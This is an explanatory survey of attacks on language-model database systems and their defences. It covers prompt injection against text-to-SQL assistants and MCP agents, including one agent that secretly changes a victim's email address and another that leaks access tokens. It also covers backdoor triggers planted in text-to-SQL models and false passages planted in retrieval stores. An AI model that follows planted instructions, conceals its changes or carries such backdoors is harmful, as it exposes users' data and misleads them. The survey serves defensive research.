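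| Attack | Single-query assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a table, changing records or copying a table, with LangChain's default prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Changing data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% |
| Reading another user's data although the prompt forbids it | 100% | 100% |
| Stored text that makes the assistant give a false answer | 100% | 60% |
| Stored text that makes the assistant change a record and hide the change | Not applicable | 100% |

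The last attack replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset the password and take over the account. The agent then ran a second query to answer the victim's original question, so the reply looked normal.

These percentages measure how reliably a finished attack works. The researchers refined each prompt until it succeeded and then repeated it. Their first attempt to get around the ban on changing data failed. A new attacker's first attempts would probably succeed less often.

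The attacks on prompts with restrictions were repeated on six more models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run agents. Every attack worked at least partly on the five capable models. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address, but then mentioned the change in the answer or kept repeating it without ever answering. GPT-4 was the hardest to mislead and needed more elaborate prompts.

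Next, two hired security analysts attacked five open-source applications, and each analyst spent up to three hours per application. The researchers also trained a small language model on 361 prompts written for their own website, 75 of which had worked, and allowed it up to 40 attempts at each attack. Four of the applications ran with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the fifth only with GPT-4, which gave 23 combinations of application, model and attack.

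| Attack | Analysts succeeded | Automated generator succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Changing data by direct injection | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| False answer from stored text | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Hidden change from stored text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 22 of 23 | 11 of 23 |

The generator succeeded in 9 of the 11 combinations with GPT-3.5 but only 2 of the 12 with GPT-4. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later article on the same work, advises against relying on this difference because the human analysts still broke the GPT-4 versions.

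Developers can learn more from the attacks that were impossible. The code of one application, Dataherald, blocked any command that changes data, which ruled out both kinds of unauthorised change. Another, Na2SQL, ran exactly one query per question, so text stored in the database could not trigger a second one. Neither restriction prevented false answers.

The analysts attacked local copies of the applications, which were fairly small projects. The results therefore show that the flaw was common in publicly available code, but not how many companies ran that code on real data.

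### Newer models and commercial agents

All of those models are now old. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in agents that analyse company data by running SQL and, in most cases, Python. They wrote 25 attacks for each of 14 techniques and ran them on four open-source agents and two commercial services. To compare models, they also ran all 350 attacks on DB-GPT, one of the open-source agents, with four models. The table gives the attack success rates for five techniques and for all 14 together.

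| Technique | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in stored data | 44% | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| Other program code planted in stored data | 48% | 16% | 44% | 68% |
| False claim in stored data that the user has wider access | 0% | 16% | 4% | 24% |
| Forbidden request made late in a long session | 12% | 12% | 28% | 44% |
| Forged policy document | 44% | 28% | 28% | 36% |
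| All 14 techniques | 18% | 17% | 17% | 36% |

Three of the models resisted more than four fifths of the attacks, but none blocked them all, and no model was best against every technique. SQL planted in stored data succeeded in 11 or 12 of 25 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but in only 6 of 25 on DeepSeek V3.2, the weakest model overall. With so few attacks per technique, this difference may not be reliable.

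These rates can't be compared directly with the earlier ones of nearly 100%, because Wang and colleagues fixed all their attacks in advance, while Pedro and colleagues' analysts kept trying until something worked. A persistent attacker would probably do better than the table suggests. The definition of success also varies by technique. The first four counted as successful if they had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply, while a forged document had to bring the agent's answer within 10% of the attacker's chosen figure.

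In May 2026, attempts to make commercial agents do something unauthorised succeeded in 1 of 150 tries against Databricks' Genie Code and 18 of 125 against Google's BigQuery agent. But when the attacker supplied a document with a false rule or a forged policy, both agents gave the figure the attacker wanted in 80% to 88% of tests. This attack needs no forbidden query because the agent reads only permitted data and then calculates the wrong answer.

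Wang and colleagues attribute Genie Code's resistance to attacks to strong policy instructions that stay in force throughout a session, because the agent often cited a policy when it refused. Databricks' access controls also restricted the agent during the tests. The experiment does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the access controls, so it is weak evidence that instructions alone would work as well.

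### Agents with standing access

Developers also give general-purpose agents a permanent connection to a database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents use outside tools. An MCP server is a program that holds the database password and runs the agent's queries.

In mid-2025 the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an AI agent connected to Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes and explains the company's account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. Later, a developer asks the agent, which runs in the code editor Cursor, to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the instructions and follows them, copying access tokens from a private table into a new message on the ticket. The attacker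 then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The agent could read the private table because it used an account called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security. Willison attributes the leak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. One MCP server supplied all three. A read-only connection would have removed the last of these, because the agent could not have written to the ticket.

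Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), accepted that connecting an agent to live data without further safeguards can leak that data. It disputed that MCP bypasses row-level security, but conceded that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Both claims can be true because PostgreSQL still enforces row-level security but exempts the account the server used. Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. The demonstration used a database set up for the purpose, so it shows that the attack can work, but not that anyone has been attacked this way.

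Excessive privileges are common beyond Supabase. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. For 207 of them (81.5%), the setup instructions called for more privileges than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for full administrative control, although 31 of those servers contained only commands to read or add rows. The researchers also found passwords or other login details in the code of 46 repositories.

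The 81.5% figure may be somewhat too high, because the comparison covers only operations visible in the source code, and a server built to run any SQL that a model writes may contain few commands of its own. But broad privileges are also most dangerous on such a server.

### Limits that hold whatever the model writes

Defences differ in whether they still work after an attacker has completely misled the model. All but the last in this table do.

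| Defence | What it prevents | What remains possible | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database account with narrow permissions | Access to any other table or operation | Misuse of the permitted data | Not measured |
| Read-only database account | Changes to data | Leaks, false answers, slow queries | Not measured |
| Filter that passes only SELECT commands | Most changes to data | Leaks, false answers, slow queries | 0.7 ms per query |
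| Rewriting queries to cover only the user's own rows | Reading other users' rows in the listed tables | False answers, slow queries | 1.87 ms per query |
| MAP | Operations above a server's assigned level | Reading the wrong tables | 0.028 ms per query and 13.6% lower throughput |
| Second model that checks query results | Most instructions hidden in stored text | Direct injection, and any text the guard misses | Roughly 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per check |

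Database permissions are the most dependable defense. If the assistant's account cannot read the table of passwords, no prompt can make the assistant read it. The principle of least privilege is to give each account only the access its task requires. The shop's customer assistant, for instance, needs to read orders and products but not to delete anything.

Wang and colleagues point out that many agents connect through one shared account, so the database can't tell which user is asking. Row-level security can restrict the café's owner to the café's orders only if the application passes on the owner's identity with every query. The application must take that identity from the login, because if the model supplied the customer number, malicious text could make it supply a different one.

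Even then, permissions stop direct injection better than indirect injection. A customer who misleads the assistant gets only the data that customer is allowed to see. But when an employee's assistant reads a malicious delivery note, it acts with the employee's permissions, which may cover every order in the shop. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer was probably allowed to read the access tokens, and they leaked because the agent could also write to a place the attacker could read.

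A read-only account closes that route, but an agent that can also send email or open web pages can still send data out in those ways. In its current documentation, Supabase recommends read-only mode as the default, which runs the agent's queries as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write. The company regards prompt injection as the main concern even in this mode, since the agent may still show private data to the wrong person.

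A read-only account also does not limit how much work a query causes, as the attack on Baidu-UNIT showed. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, an agent called LAMBDA tried to combine every row of one table with every row of another, when both tables had 13.8 million rows. It could not cancel the query and stayed unresponsive for 30 minutes. A time limit set in the database would have stopped the query.

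Filtering and rewriting act between the model and the database. Pedro and colleagues built both into LangShield, their set of extensions to LangChain. Its filter can reject everything except SELECT commands. Its rewriter replaces each sensitive table with a version that contains only the user's own rows. If the café's owner, customer 42, asks for order totals and the model writes a query for everyone's, the rewriter changes it to:

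```sql
SELECT total FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 42) AS own_orders;
```

In the team's tests, the filter blocked every attack that changed data, and the rewriter blocked every attempt to read other users' records. But the developer has to list each sensitive table in advance and may forget one. A filter can also misclassify a command. In PostgreSQL, for example, a SELECT may call a function that changes data, and a filter that checks only the type of command would let it through. A properly restricted account would normally still prevent the change, so filtering is a useful addition to permissions but a poor replacement for them.

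Ma and colleagues built MAP for servers that already share an account with more privileges than they need. It runs in the operating system's kernel and gives each MCP server a maximum level: reading, changing data, or administration. When a server sends a query, MAP finds the first SQL keyword and blocks the query if that keyword requires a higher level. When the researchers ran 123 public servers under MAP, normal queries still worked and the blocked ones did not appear in the database's logs. MAP has the same weakness with functions, and it lets through messages in formats it doesn't recognise. It is also designed for an MCP server and a database that run on the same machine. Ma and colleagues describe giving each server its own account with minimal privileges as a strong alternative.

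A more drastic option is to keep stored text away from the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an SQL agent in which instructions hidden in the database cannot influence any model, although users can still have the results of a single query analysed and charted. This design leaves out step 4 of the loop above. The agent therefore loses the ability to choose its next query based on the last result, which is a large part of what makes agents useful. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that such designs force developers to predict which data future tasks will need. It proposes that the database track where data goes, so that unchecked text never reaches a prompt.

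Strict limits also make these systems less useful. Fei and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* that when a database rejects a query, the user gets an error even if another query could have answered the question with permitted data. Some databases hide the forbidden values without an error, which can be worse. A manager allowed to see only orders to Lyon might ask for the shop's total sales and receive the total for Lyon, with no sign that the figure is incomplete.

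### Defences that rely on a model's judgement

The simplest defence is to describe the access rules in the prompt and ask the model to follow them. Fei and colleagues tested how well this works when nobody is attacking. They took 53 databases from standard text-to-SQL tests, invented plausible job roles for each, and gave every role access to certain columns and operations. The model received a question, a role and the role's permissions, and had to write permitted SQL or refuse.

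GPT-5 sometimes broke the access rules even on the easiest set of questions, though relatively rarely. On a harder set, a small model specialised in SQL produced forbidden queries in 65% of cases. Some models reasoned correctly that they should refuse and then wrote the forbidden query anyway. Extra training and worked examples in the prompt helped only a little. If models break access rules when users ask honest questions, they are unlikely to enforce those rules against an attacker. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) observes that developers of text-to-SQL models generally assume that the database's permissions will catch violations, which is reasonable only if someone has set those permissions.

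LangShield's guard is a second language model that checks query results before the main model reads them. It has no access to the database, so an attacker who misleads it cannot directly produce a harmful query. With GPT-3.5 as its model, the guard caught 55% of 60 malicious texts when given only the results, 88% when also given the user's question, and 100% when prompted to write out its reasoning first. Rebuff, a general detector of prompt injection, caught about 80%.

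With a small specialised classifier placed before it to save time, the guard caught 99.55% of a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts, missing about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but with a sample that small, it could still interrupt up to about 2% of harmless queries. Pedro and colleagues report an average of 0.43 seconds per check, although their total of 64 seconds for 60 texts works out at 1.07 seconds.

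The larger test set consisted of the analysts' texts and variations that a language model generated from them. The analysts wrote their texts to mislead the assistant, not to fool a guard as well. An attacker who knows about the guard can write text to fool both models, so the detection rate may then be much lower.

Supabase also reduced the risk without eliminating it, using less formal measures. It wrapped query results in warnings telling the model to ignore any commands inside them, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. The company now advises developers never to connect agents to production data, and to use test copies or anonymised records instead. An attacker who takes over such an agent finds little worth stealing, but a shop cannot follow this advice if its assistant has to answer questions about real orders.

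Many agents can also ask a person to approve each query. This could have stopped the Supabase attack if the developer had noticed that the agent, asked to list tickets, was about to read a table of access tokens. Supabase recommends leaving approval on but warns that people grow tired of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers approving every step impractical because each question and query adds more requests. Approval is more realistic for a few rare operations, such as changing a customer's email address, where the person can see the old and new values before agreeing.

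## Backdoors in text-to-SQL models

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a text-to-SQL model's training so that it writes harmful SQL when a question contains a chosen trigger and normal SQL otherwise. Unlike prompt injection, which targets a model that its developers trained in good faith, a backdoor attack doesn't need to override the model's instructions, because the model has learned the harmful command as the correct translation of the question.

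### How a trigger gets tied to harmful SQL

Developers often make a text-to-SQL model by fine-tuning a general language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Each example pairs a question with the SQL that answers it. To plant a backdoor, the attacker copies some of these pairs, adds the trigger to the question and changes the SQL. For the online shop, two pairs might look like this:

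| Question | SQL the model learns to write |
|---|---|
| Which orders did customer 42 place? | A search for customer 42's orders |
| The same question with the trigger added | The same search with its condition disabled, which returns all 10,000 orders |

Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers), w, to minimise

Σ L(f_w(q), s) + Σ L(f_w(q + t), s′).

The first sum covers the clean pairs of question q and SQL s. The second covers the poisoned pairs, where t is the trigger and s′ is the harmful SQL. The loss L is small when the model gives a high probability to each successive piece of the example's SQL.

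The two sums hardly conflict. If the trigger never appears in the clean questions, the model learns what the trigger means only from the poisoned pairs, and it can learn them without changing its answer to any other question. The poisoned pairs are also easy to learn, because the harmful part follows much the same pattern every time.

### Who could plant a backdoor

The attacker needs some control over the training data or the model. They could be the creator of a public dataset, an insider at a company that supplies models, or anyone who fine-tunes an open model and uploads it to a sharing site such as Hugging Face. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, add that an attacker might inflate a poisoned model's popularity figures to attract downloads, or replace a model that a company already trusts with the poisoned one.

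Somebody also has to enter the trigger. An attacker with access to the finished application can type it and receive the stolen rows. If an ordinary user enters it by accident, the backdoor can still cause damage, such as deleting a table, but any extra rows go to that user. Frequent accidental use of the trigger would also expose the backdoor.

### Three memorised sentences

Besides attacking commercial applications, Peng and colleagues planted backdoors in four open models: BART-Base, BART-Large, T5-Base and T5-3B. The models range from 140 million to 3 billion parameters. They assumed the attacker was an insider at a model supplier.

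Peng and colleagues used three fixed sentences, unrelated to any database, as triggers. They paired each with a harmful command that disclosed details of the database system, deleted a system database or tied up the server. They then combined each sentence with each of the 140 databases in the training set of Spider, a standard text-to-SQL dataset, and added the resulting 420 examples to its 7,000 training questions.

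They then tried the three sentences on 20 databases the models had not seen. All 60 combinations produced the planted command on all four models. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by −1.0 to +1.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

The 100% success rate was for a relatively easy task. The trigger was the entire question, and the command was the same for every database, so each model only had to memorise three sentences and three replies. It is harder to hide a trigger inside a real question and fit the harmful SQL to that question.

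### TrojanSQL and its two kinds of target

In *TrojanSQL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), a different group from PACE's, attempted this harder version. Their boolean-based attack adds an always-true condition to the query, as ordinary SQL injection often does. The condition looks normal because it uses a column already in the query. The trigger is one or more meaningless fragments of text scattered through the question.

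The union-based attack appends the results of a second query, such as a list of the database's tables or customers' login names. Its trigger is a fluent request for that information at the end of the question. This is close to direct prompt injection, since a clean model might also generate the second query.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned six fine-tuned models, which then produced the planted kind of SQL for between 99.3% and 99.9% of the triggered questions. But the training set held 9,420 poisoned examples and only 8,577 clean ones, a proportion too high to hide in someone else's dataset. In a more realistic test on one of the models, LGESQL, the attack still succeeded 86.3% of the time with one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, or about 86 in total.

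Accuracy on clean questions fell by an average of only 0.4 percentage points across the six models. But LGESQL's score on a rare type of query, which combines the results of two searches, fell from 61.6 to 55.2. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss this drop.

The team also attacked Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, by putting poisoned examples in its prompt instead of its training data. Up to 89% of these attacks succeeded. The attacker here is a dishonest company that runs the text-to-SQL service and writes the prompt. It already controls the SQL its customers receive, so it has little need for a backdoor.

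### ToxicSQL and less conspicuous triggers

ToxicSQL, an attack by Lin and colleagues, uses triggers that are harder to notice. One type is the name of an operating-system command at the start of the question, and another is unusual punctuation at the end. The attack counts as successful only if the SQL contains the planted element and runs, which is a stricter test than TrojanSQL's.

The table shows the results for T5-Base on Spider's development questions, with four triggers for each target. Poisoned examples amounted to 10% of the original training set for the deletion attack and 4.47% for the others.

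| Planted change to the SQL | Effect | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions become a comment, which the database ignores | Every row comes back | 81–86% |
| A built-in delay | The database waits | 78–83% |
| A second command | The database deletes a table | 72–73% |
| A condition that is always true | Every row comes back | 58–71% |

The poisoned models answered between 60.0% and 61.7% of the clean questions correctly, compared with 61.5% for a clean T5-Base. On Spider's test questions, which concern other databases, the highest attack success rate was 84.8%.

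The attack also worked on T5-Small, which has 60 million parameters, and on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a newer model for writing code. Four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with a single backdoor, produced the harmful SQL for 51% to 80% of triggered questions. Two of these were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. That training did not protect them, probably because it covered harmful text rather than database commands.

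Lin and colleagues chose punctuation triggers that never occur in Spider's questions. But people wrote those questions for a dataset, and users typing quickly into a chat window may punctuate less carefully, so they could activate the backdoor by accident more often than the attacker wants.

### What 0.44% means

The abstract reports that poisoning 0.44% of the data, or about 31 of Spider's 7,000 training examples, gave a success rate of 79.41%. The table shows how the success rate varied with the number of poisoned examples. Its last three rows are for the attack that comments out the query's conditions.

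| Share poisoned | Number of examples | Attack success rate | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11% | about 8 | 0% | Not reported |
| 0.24% | about 17 | 61.3% | Not reported |
| 0.44% | about 31 | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| 2.20% | 154 | 80.6% | 57.6% |
| 4.47% | about 313 | 81–86% | 61–62% |

With 31 poisoned examples, accuracy on clean questions was 5.2 percentage points below the clean model's, or about 54 more wrong answers out of 1,034. Surprisingly, larger numbers of poisoned examples reduced accuracy less, perhaps partly because of chance differences between training runs. The small number of poisoned examples and the nearly unchanged accuracy come from different experiments.

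The number of examples matters most to an attacker who secretly adds them to someone else's dataset. Lin and colleagues mainly assume an attacker who does the fine-tuning, and who can therefore use as many as necessary.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker who contributes to a dataset needs about the same number of poisoned examples even when the dataset is much larger. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In each case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training data. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a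 trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

If text-to-SQL models behave the same way, about 31 examples would also be enough in a dataset of 100,000, or 0.03% of the data. ToxicSQL's results can't confirm this, because the dataset always had 7,000 clean examples, so the number and the share of poisoned ones rose together. TrojanSQL's experiments have the same limitation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model for a single task and went through the data many times, whereas Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were scattered through the general text used for pretraining. The difference between 31 and 250 therefore doesn't mean that SQL backdoors are eight times easier to plant.

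### What further training does to a backdoor

A company that downloads a model may fine-tune it again on its own clean data. Lin and colleagues simulated this by giving 80% of Spider's training set to the attacker and 20% to the company. The company's training made almost no difference to the backdoors' success rates, which went from 75.1% to 77.1% for one backdoor and from 80.3% to 77.6% for another. Clean questions don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalize the model's response to it.

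Longer training may help more. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The rate depended on how they had planted the backdoor.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favours those that score well, can instead strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included some poisoned examples, which taught the models to send the user's question to the attacker's server and use its reply. After fine-tuning, the models did so in at most 0.2% of cases. But the server returned correct answers, so these rare calls earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning on clean data. Afterwards, the models called the server for 40% to 98% of questions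 of the kinds used in training, and for 13% to 30% of other questions.

Text-to-SQL questions made up a third of the fine-tuning data and were also part of the reinforcement learning, but the result probably doesn't extend to backdoors that produce harmful SQL. Lai and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning amplifies only behaviour that raises the reward. A developer training a text-to-SQL model would normally reward queries that return the right rows, so a query that returns everyone's orders or deletes a table would score badly. If the trigger never came up during this training, the backdoor might survive.

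The greater danger for a company with a text-to-SQL agent is a leak, because each call to the attacker's server contains the whole prompt, which includes the user's question and may also describe the company's tables. Blocking unapproved outside connections during training and use would stop the attack, since the agent has to reach that server for it to work.

### Finding the trigger or the harmful SQL

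One way to detect a backdoor is to look for triggers in users' questions. ONION, a detector that both the TrojanSQL and ToxicSQL studies tested, removes each word in turn and checks whether the rest becomes more predictable to a language model, which makes meaningless fragments stand out. At the best setting in the TrojanSQL study, ONION caught 96% of the questions with meaningless fragments and 74% to 81% of those with fluent requests. But 41% of the questions it flagged were clean. Since the test had almost equal numbers of clean and triggered questions, ONION must have flagged more than half of the clean ones.

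Lin and colleagues used a stricter setting for ONION that flagged only 8% of clean questions. It caught 46% to 80% of the questions with command names, but at most 26% of those with unusual punctuation, and none for one punctuation mark. The grammar checker LanguageTool flagged questions with punctuation triggers slightly less often than clean ones, and GPT-4o rated them at most slightly more suspicious.

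An application could instead clean up every question before the model reads it, for example by ending each one with a single question mark. This should remove many punctuation triggers without having to recognise them, but not triggers that are fluent requests. Having another model reword the question might remove other triggers. When Lin and colleagues tested reworded questions, they added the trigger after the rewording, and the attack still worked up to 91% of the time. This shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on the exact question, but not whether rewording would remove the trigger.

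The application can also check the SQL before running it. Three tools for checking SQL code, SQLFluff, SQLLint and SonarQube (with 189 rules), flagged none of ToxicSQL's harmful queries. This is weak evidence against checking in general, because such tools mostly look for poor style and programming mistakes. Lin and colleagues recommend a filter that looks for typical signs of injection, but they did not measure how well one works. Such a filter should easily catch commands that delete data or delay the database. TrojanSQL's always-true conditions are harder to spot because they resemble normal ones. Narrow database permissions and rewriting queries to cover only the user's own rows limit the harm even if nobody recognises the attack.

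A third approach is to examine the model itself. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares methods of detecting a backdoor from a model's internal activity. The researchers trained a code-writing model to write parameterized queries unless the prompt gave a certain year, in which case it pasted users' text into the SQL. The harm comes later, when somebody exploits the vulnerable program. The researchers knew what they had planted, but a company inspecting a downloaded model would not know whether it had a trigger or what the trigger was.

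### How much depends on trust

The teams in these studies all poisoned their own text-to-SQL models, and none reports finding a backdoor planted by someone else. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided commercial systems. *NLI4DB* (2025), a review of systems that let people query databases in ordinary language, describes research on such vulnerabilities as relatively limited.

The attack also depends on the victim using an untrustworthy model, dataset or service. A company that gets its model from a reputable supplier and writes its own training examples is not exposed to models or data uploaded by strangers, but it is still exposed to a dishonest insider or a break-in at the supplier. *NLI4DB* repeats the TrojanSQL team's advice to use recognised datasets and verified sources for models, and to test outside services thoroughly before connecting them.

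An untrusted dataset is easier to check than an untrusted model. The harmful SQL has to appear in the training examples, so a reviewer can search for it without knowing the trigger. For example, a command that deletes a table doesn't belong in a dataset for answering customers' questions. A company that downloads only the trained model has no examples to inspect, and what the model learned from them is spread across millions or billions of numbers.

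## Poisoning document stores that language models retrieve from

A company's language model can be trustworthy and still give customers false answers if an attacker has planted a false passage among the documents it reads. The passage states a falsehood as fact, and the model repeats it. The attacker doesn't have to hide instructions in the passage, as one might in a delivery note, or have access to the model's training.

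### How a planted passage reaches the model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called the retriever chooses which passages the language model reads. The passages' embeddings usually sit in a vector database, which is designed to find the closest ones quickly. The retriever compares the question's embedding, q, with each passage's embedding, t, by calculating

sim(q, t) = (q · t) / (‖q‖ × ‖t‖).

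Here q · t means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products, and ‖q‖ is the length of q when drawn as an arrow. The whole expression is the cosine similarity. Some retrievers skip the division and use q · t alone. The retriever then passes the k highest-scoring passages to the model.

Suppose the online shop's assistant searches customer reviews as well as the shop's own documents, and retrieves two passages per question. An attacker expects customers to ask whether they may return an opened coffee machine, so the attacker posts a review that repeats this question and then claims that the shop never takes back opened machines. In the table, each embedding has three numbers instead of hundreds and a length of about 1, so the similarity is q · t. The question's embedding is (0.80, 0.60, 0).

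| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Planted review | (0.80, 0.58, 0.15) | 0.99 |
| Returns policy | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.96 |
| Cleaning instructions for coffee machines | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.77 |
| Warranty repairs | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.48 |
| Delivery times | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 |

The returns policy, for example, scores 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96. The planted review replaces the cleaning instructions, so the model now receives the review and the returns policy, which contradict each other.

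According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the retriever must pick a planted passage for the chosen question, and the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Each passage therefore has two parts, one for each condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can use the expected question itself as the first part, because no other text resembles it more closely. An attacker with a copy of the retriever can instead adjust this part to raise the passage's score. A language model writes the second part, which supports the false answer, and the attacker checks that a model shown only this text gives that answer.

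Poisoned passages are unreliable when they contain only the question or only the false claim. On one dataset, passages with only the question always reached the model but produced the false answer just 3% of the time. Passages with only the false claim succeeded only 69% of the time, because the retriever picked about half of them.

### From five planted passages to one

Zou and colleagues presented their attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They took 100 factual questions from each of three standard datasets: Natural Questions (2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million web documents). They planted five passages per question. Contriever, a public retriever, passed five passages to Google's PaLM 2. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the attacker's answer.

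The success rates were 97%, 99% and 91%. A reply that mentions the false answer only to reject it could count as a success under this definition, but the researchers got similar rates when they read the replies themselves. The attack also succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

These results are weak evidence of how a model handles conflicting sources, because the model was given few of them. With five passages planted and five retrieved, 96% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions came from the attacker. When the retriever fetched more than five, more of the passages were legitimate and the attack's success rate fell.

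*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to one poisoned passage per question. In its attack, CorruptRAG, the passage includes the correct answer but describes it as outdated, which can lead the model to disregard the legitimate passages. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

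On Natural Questions, with Contriever retrieving five passages for GPT-4o-mini, a version of CorruptRAG with fixed wording made the system give the attacker's answer 97% of the time. A second version, which a language model rewrites as natural prose, succeeded 95% of the time and is meant to affect related questions too. A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 69% of the time in the same test. Retrieving 30 passages instead of five made little difference to CorruptRAG's success rate.

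False claims are also harder to screen out than instructions. When Zhang and colleagues tried a passage that instructed the model to give the false answer, screening the retrieved texts with a language model cut the attack's success rate to 6%. The same screening caught only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones.

*ToxicRAG*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a longer passage that presents the accepted answer as once correct, describes made-up events that changed it, and names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. With four small models, the attack succeeded 86% to 91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO.

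However, the document stores in this test were small. The one for Natural Questions held 115 to 127 honest passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half its passages were planted. On MS-MARCO, where the store held 9,139 honest passages, the retriever found a planted passage for only 66% of the questions. Two other attack papers from September 2026, *Divide and Doubt* and *InceptionRAG*, tested more realistic stores with millions of documents.

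Lu and colleagues report that ToxicRAG outperformed earlier attacks by up to 11 percentage points. AuthChain, an attack from Chang, Li and colleagues' *One Shot Dominance*, came closest on Natural Questions, with a success rate of 80% to 83%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The table compares the tests on Natural Questions. The last row is from *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), which repeated the CorruptRAG attack with a newer model.

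| Attack | Planted passages per question | Honest passages in the store | Retriever and passages retrieved | Model | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2.7 million | Contriever, 5 | PaLM 2 | The reply contains the attacker's answer | 97% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 2.7 million | Contriever, 5 | GPT-4o-mini | The system gives the attacker's answer | 95–97% |
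| ToxicRAG | 1 | 115–127 | MiniLM, 5 | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | A judge model finds that the reply adopts the attacker's answer and the reply before the attack did not | 86–91% |
| CorruptRAG, repeated by Korn | 1 | 2.7 million | Contriever, 10 | GPT-5-mini | A judge model finds the attacker's answer and not the correct one | 83% |

### Agents, debates and wider reading

All these tests used the simplest design, in which the retriever runs once and the model answers from what it returns. Korn compared this design with three others, all based on GPT-5-mini. The agentic design lets the model run several searches and reword them. In the debate design, ten agents read one passage each and argue until they agree or run out of rounds, then another model writes the answer. The recursive design gathers every passage from the relevant Wikipedia articles, typically about 2,600 passages,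 and has the model write code to search and compare them.

Korn used 921 questions for which Contriever found a passage with the correct answer, and planted one false passage per question. Some of the planted passages were CorruptRAG passages and others were plainly written false statements. The success rates below cover only cases where the design answered the question correctly before the attack and the planted passage reached the model.

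| Design | Correct answers without an attack | Success of a plain false passage | Success of a CorruptRAG passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The agentic design halved CorruptRAG's success rate without losing accuracy. Further searches probably help because they can retrieve more unpoisoned passages. Zou and colleagues had also found agents harder to mislead, though attacks using five planted passages per question still succeeded 52% to 72% of the time.

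The debate result is more surprising because nine of the ten agents had honest passages. But even without an attack, Korn's version failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, far more than in the original work on this design, so it is a poor test of whether debate can help. The recursive design did best, but it also read far more honest text than the others, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of its method from that of the extra reading.

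Claiming that the correct answer is outdated made a large difference in the simple and agentic designs but almost none in the debate. CorruptRAG's passages also reached the model nearly every time, whereas the plain ones reached it for only about 61.5% of the questions in every design except the recursive one. An honest mistake in a company's documents would resemble the plain passages, so these figures also suggest how often an outdated page might mislead an assistant.

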